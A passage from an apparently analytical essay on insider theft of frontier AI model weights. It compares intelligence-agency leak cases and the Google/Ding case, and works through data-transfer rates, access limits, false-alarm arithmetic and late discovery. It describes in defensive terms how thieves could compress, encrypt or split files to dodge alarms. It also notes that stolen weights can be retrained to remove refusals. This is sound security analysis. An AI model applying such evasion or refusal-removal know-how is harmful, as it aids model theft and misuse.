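RAND's 2024 study cites the same losses at US intelligence agencies, along with breaches at Google and Microsoft, as evidence for a more modest claim, that heavy spending on security does not rule out a severe breach. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, went further in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), saying that most US national security agencies had failed to prevent breaches. But he warned against fatalism, because better security raises the resources an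 attacker needs even if it is never perfect.

An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, relies on breaches at AI companies, including the theft from Google and a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system. These examples don't depend on an analogy with a spy agency, but they involve designs and other technical information, so they are better evidence that AI companies lose secrets than that a thief could steal terabytes of weights undetected.

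Money protects a system only if it is spent on that system, so the agencies' overall budgets are less relevant than they seem. The CIA task force found that the agency's frequent security reviews and training concentrated on privileged users of the main office network, and left out privileged users of the separate mission systems and developers with extraordinary access. The tools stolen in the Vault 7 case were on a network with almost no monitoring, so the case is little evidence about whether monitoring works. The NSA cases are harder to interpret, because auditors found important controls unfinished at the agency, but nobody has published which controls Martin and Pho faced.

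This weakens the claim that the agencies did their best and failed, but it gives little reassurance about AI companies. The CIA's programmers neglected security because of pressure to produce tools. Nevo described similar pressure in AI, where the rush to market had left the software for training and running models less secure than most other software.

Companies have weaker vetting than the NSA. A standard government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The article also reports that, by some counts, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and that investigators might be unable to complete checks on many of the people a secret project would want to hire. But companies' youth and small budgets can't fully explain missed thefts, because Google had neither problem and still missed Ding's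 uploads.

A company also has some advantages over the NSA. The agency has to let many analysts search widely across old and complicated networks, while a company can decide where to keep its weights before it trains a model. The company can copy the agency's reforms too. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden's disclosures, told AI Frontiers that the agency had started to treat trusted insiders as a threat. It required two people to approve decisions about sensitive data, watched staff for unusual behavior and ran independent audits. The 2016 audit found that the NSA had only partly carried out one two-person rule, but applying such a rule to a few files is a much smaller job than applying it across an intelligence agency.

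The argument depends most heavily on the remaining claim, that weights are as hard to watch as documents.

### A few very large files

Even if Martin took all fifty terabytes from work, he removed an average of one terabyte about every 146 days. If the true total was five terabytes, he averaged one terabyte every four years. Someone stealing the weights of a leading model would probably have to move far more data in far less time than Martin did.

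A portable drive that writes 100 megabytes a second can store a terabyte in under three hours. The size of the weights therefore helps a company detect theft only if it measures copying where it happens and someone responds within hours.

Weights also differ from documents in how much a thief gains from a partial copy. Many of Martin's documents were useful by themselves, so he gained something every time he got past the guards, but someone with a tenth of a model's weights usually can't run the model. An alarm halfway through a theft of weights may therefore prevent the company's loss altogether, while an alarm halfway through a theft of documents only limits the agency's loss.

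A thief can shrink the model before taking it. Nevo pointed out that models work reasonably well when engineers store each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. That would reduce a 2-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, which would take about 73 days to remove at Martin's highest possible average rate. But the thief would first have to run a program that reads all of the original files, which gives the company another chance to notice.

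Ding's method shows why the location of an alarm matters. According to the US Department of Justice, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The information therefore left the network in files he had made himself. A weights thief could likewise compress, encrypt or split the files before sending them. An alarm that looks for familiar content at the edge of the network might miss them, but an alarm that goes off when someone opens the original files would not depend on what the thief did next.

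Such an alarm is practical only if few people have a reason to open the originals. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies would not require direct access to the full weights of a leading model. In one arrangement he described, researchers could run any program on the weights but receive only 100 bits of output a second. At that speed, extracting one terabyte would take about 2,500 years.

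### Copies on many machines

One objection to this optimism is that companies load a model onto many servers, often in several data centers, to serve customers. Researchers also load it for experiments, and engineers move new versions from the machines that trained them to the machines that serve the public. Each copy is another place to steal from, and the legitimate transfers make large movements of data look normal. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways an attacker could get in.

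In 2024 Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He also believed that companies had not fully moved their copies into central systems that control and record access. Some have since tightened their rules, including Anthropic with its two-person approval. But the people who build and repair these systems still handle the weights in their ordinary work. The whole model fits on a pocket-sized disk, and AI Frontiers notes that copying the files is trivial for anyone whose transfer speed isn't limited.

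Nevo used a calculation to show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose a company gives 50 employees full access and is 98 percent sure that each of them would never leak the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64 percent. With 20 people it would be 33 percent, and with 300 it would be over 99 percent.

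The assumed 2 percent risk per person looks high for ordinary employees. At that rate, about 27,000 of the 1.36 million people counted as holding Top Secret clearances in fiscal 2016 would have been thieves. Nevo had in mind employees who might face bribery, extortion or an appeal to their beliefs, and a foreign state could concentrate its efforts on a group of 50. Even so, the calculation is more useful for comparing group sizes than for predicting how often leaks will happen.

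The optimists describe how a company could handle its weights, while their critics describe actual practice in 2024. The best real-world test of the optimistic view is the CIA's multi-terabyte "Gold" folder. WikiLeaks probably never got it, since it kept publishing older versions of the tools, which were harder to exploit. But the folder was also better protected than the rest of the network, so it doesn't show what would happen to a large file that anyone is allowed to copy.

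### Five false alarms a day

Suppose that a company with 5,000 employees installs software that flags unusual copying, and that on any given day the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent staff. The expected number of false alarms is:

5,000 employees × 0.001 = 5 false alarms a day

Over 250 working days, that comes to 1,250 false alarms a year. If the company has one thief that year, who copies everything in an afternoon and sets off a single alarm, only one alarm in 1,251 is real. Flagging just 0.1 percent of innocent employees each day may be excellent by ordinary standards, but an analyst who has just cleared a thousand false alarms will probably expect the next one to be false too.

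A security team could investigate five alarms a day. The greater danger is that it will check each one quickly and accept a plausible answer. Even after a genuine alarm about Ding in December 2023, Google took about three more weeks to find his earlier uploads.

A slow thief is easier to find this way if the company counts alarms by person. Suppose someone copies a little on each of 146 days, and the software flags a tenth of those days. The thief would set off about 15 alarms, while a typical innocent colleague would set off none. Some innocent people would also have high counts because their jobs involve unusual transfers, but an office that adds up each person's alarms is still much more likely to find the thief than one that closes each alarm separately. Martin and Pho removed material for years, so this kind of counting could have worked well on them if anyone was recording the right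 events.

An alarm on one named set of files can be much more sensitive. If only 20 people may copy the weights, the same 0.1 percent rate would produce one false alarm every 50 days. Even if the alarm wrongly flagged each of the 20 on one day in every twenty, the team would have only one false alarm a day to investigate, and it would have time to ask for proof.

The other 4,980 employees have no reason to copy the weights, so the company can follow up on any attempt without first defining unusual behavior. It can list the people and programs that may read its weight files and check every access against the list. The NSA could not write such a simple rule for everything Martin might open, because his need to know changed with each assignment and covered a huge number of documents.

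Most of those accesses will be automated. A server reads the weights each time it starts up, so a large service could generate thousands of legitimate reads a day. The alarm therefore needs a list of approved programs, and a thief who can change the list or one of those programs may not set it off. A strict alarm works best if server administrators cannot edit the list or erase the log.

### What a late discovery is still worth

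The NSA could still protect itself after it learned about Pho. Admiral Rogers explained to the judge that an agency that has lost control of its tools can give them up. *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the Vault 7 release similarly forced the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations. This hurt the agency, but it stopped the CIA from relying on techniques that its targets could recognize. Preparation would have reduced the harm, and the CIA's task force criticized the center that built the tools for having no plans ready in case they were exposed.

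An AI company can't retire a stolen copy of its model. It also can't watch for dangerous requests to that copy, because they don't pass through its servers, and Nevo said that a thief can remove the model's refusals with further training.

Stolen weights lose commercial value as they become outdated. According to RAND's 2026 study of AI know-how, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power its developer used. After 587 days, Google's delay in Ding's case, the rival would need less than a fifth. After five years, the length of Pho's removals, it would need less than 1 percent, so the theft would save very little computing power. A thief also saves the cost of data and skilled staff, which these figures don't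 include.

Nevo was more worried about misuse, which doesn't follow this schedule. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better model is released a few months later. He thought stolen weights might give a thief years of advantage even in a commercial race.

In one respect, however, discovering a theft late is less harmful to an AI company than to the NSA. The NSA may have to abandon a tool merely because an adversary could have seen it, so someone who only hoards files can still do great damage. An AI company can keep selling a model even if an employee has kept a copy of the weights on a disk. If the company finds the disk before anyone else has a copy, it may have lost almost nothing, even years later. Searching for stolen copies is therefore worthwhile, although the company also needs to know that no other copy exists, which is hard to prove.

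If someone else has the weights, the company can still close the route the thief used before its next model is stolen the same way. It can also warn the government about what the stolen model can do, so that others can prepare. Neither step recovers the copy, so a company would gain much more than the NSA would have from detecting a theft on the day it happens.

### Thieves who stay hidden

All four cases are public because somebody discovered them, so they are a poor sample of insider thefts. The table omits anyone who took files, used them quietly and retired. It might also have omitted the Vault 7 thief if the tools had gone to a hostile state. RAND makes the same point about attacks by well-funded states. National security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the attacks they knew about had never become public, so analyzing only detected attacks would underestimate the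 danger. Most of that evidence concerns hacking, but a state has the same reasons to hide an insider.

Agencies may also catch some thieves before they get material out and deal with them privately. The table omits these cases as well as undetected thefts, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of thefts goes unnoticed. Omitting the undetected thefts makes security look better than it is, though this is offset to an unknown degree by the missing cases where security worked. Without counts of both, the four long delays show only that such delays happen, and we can't tell whether they are typical.

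Martin, Pho and Ding were not trained agents, as far as anyone has shown, and they were careless. Martin left papers in his car, Pho kept secret files on an unsecured home computer, and Ding presented his startup at a public conference. If careless people avoided discovery for so long, a careful person might avoid it for longer. Nevo gave the example of Ana Montes, who passed secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001 while working in US intelligence. But spies also take risks that hoarders avoid. They have to contact their handlers, deliver the material and perhaps hide a payment, and a defector from the other side may give them away. Martin and Pho had no known handler for a counterintelligence officer to follow, so in that respect they may have been harder to find than a spy.

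Published cases of leaked weights offer little help in judging whether a secret theft would be detected. Someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online in 2023, but Meta had been giving them to almost anyone who asked, and Nevo said that Meta planned to release them anyway. The posting also made the leak obvious. A foreign agent would want to keep the theft hidden, and might need only one afternoon with the files. Martin and Pho took material repeatedly over several years, which gave their employers many chances to catch them.
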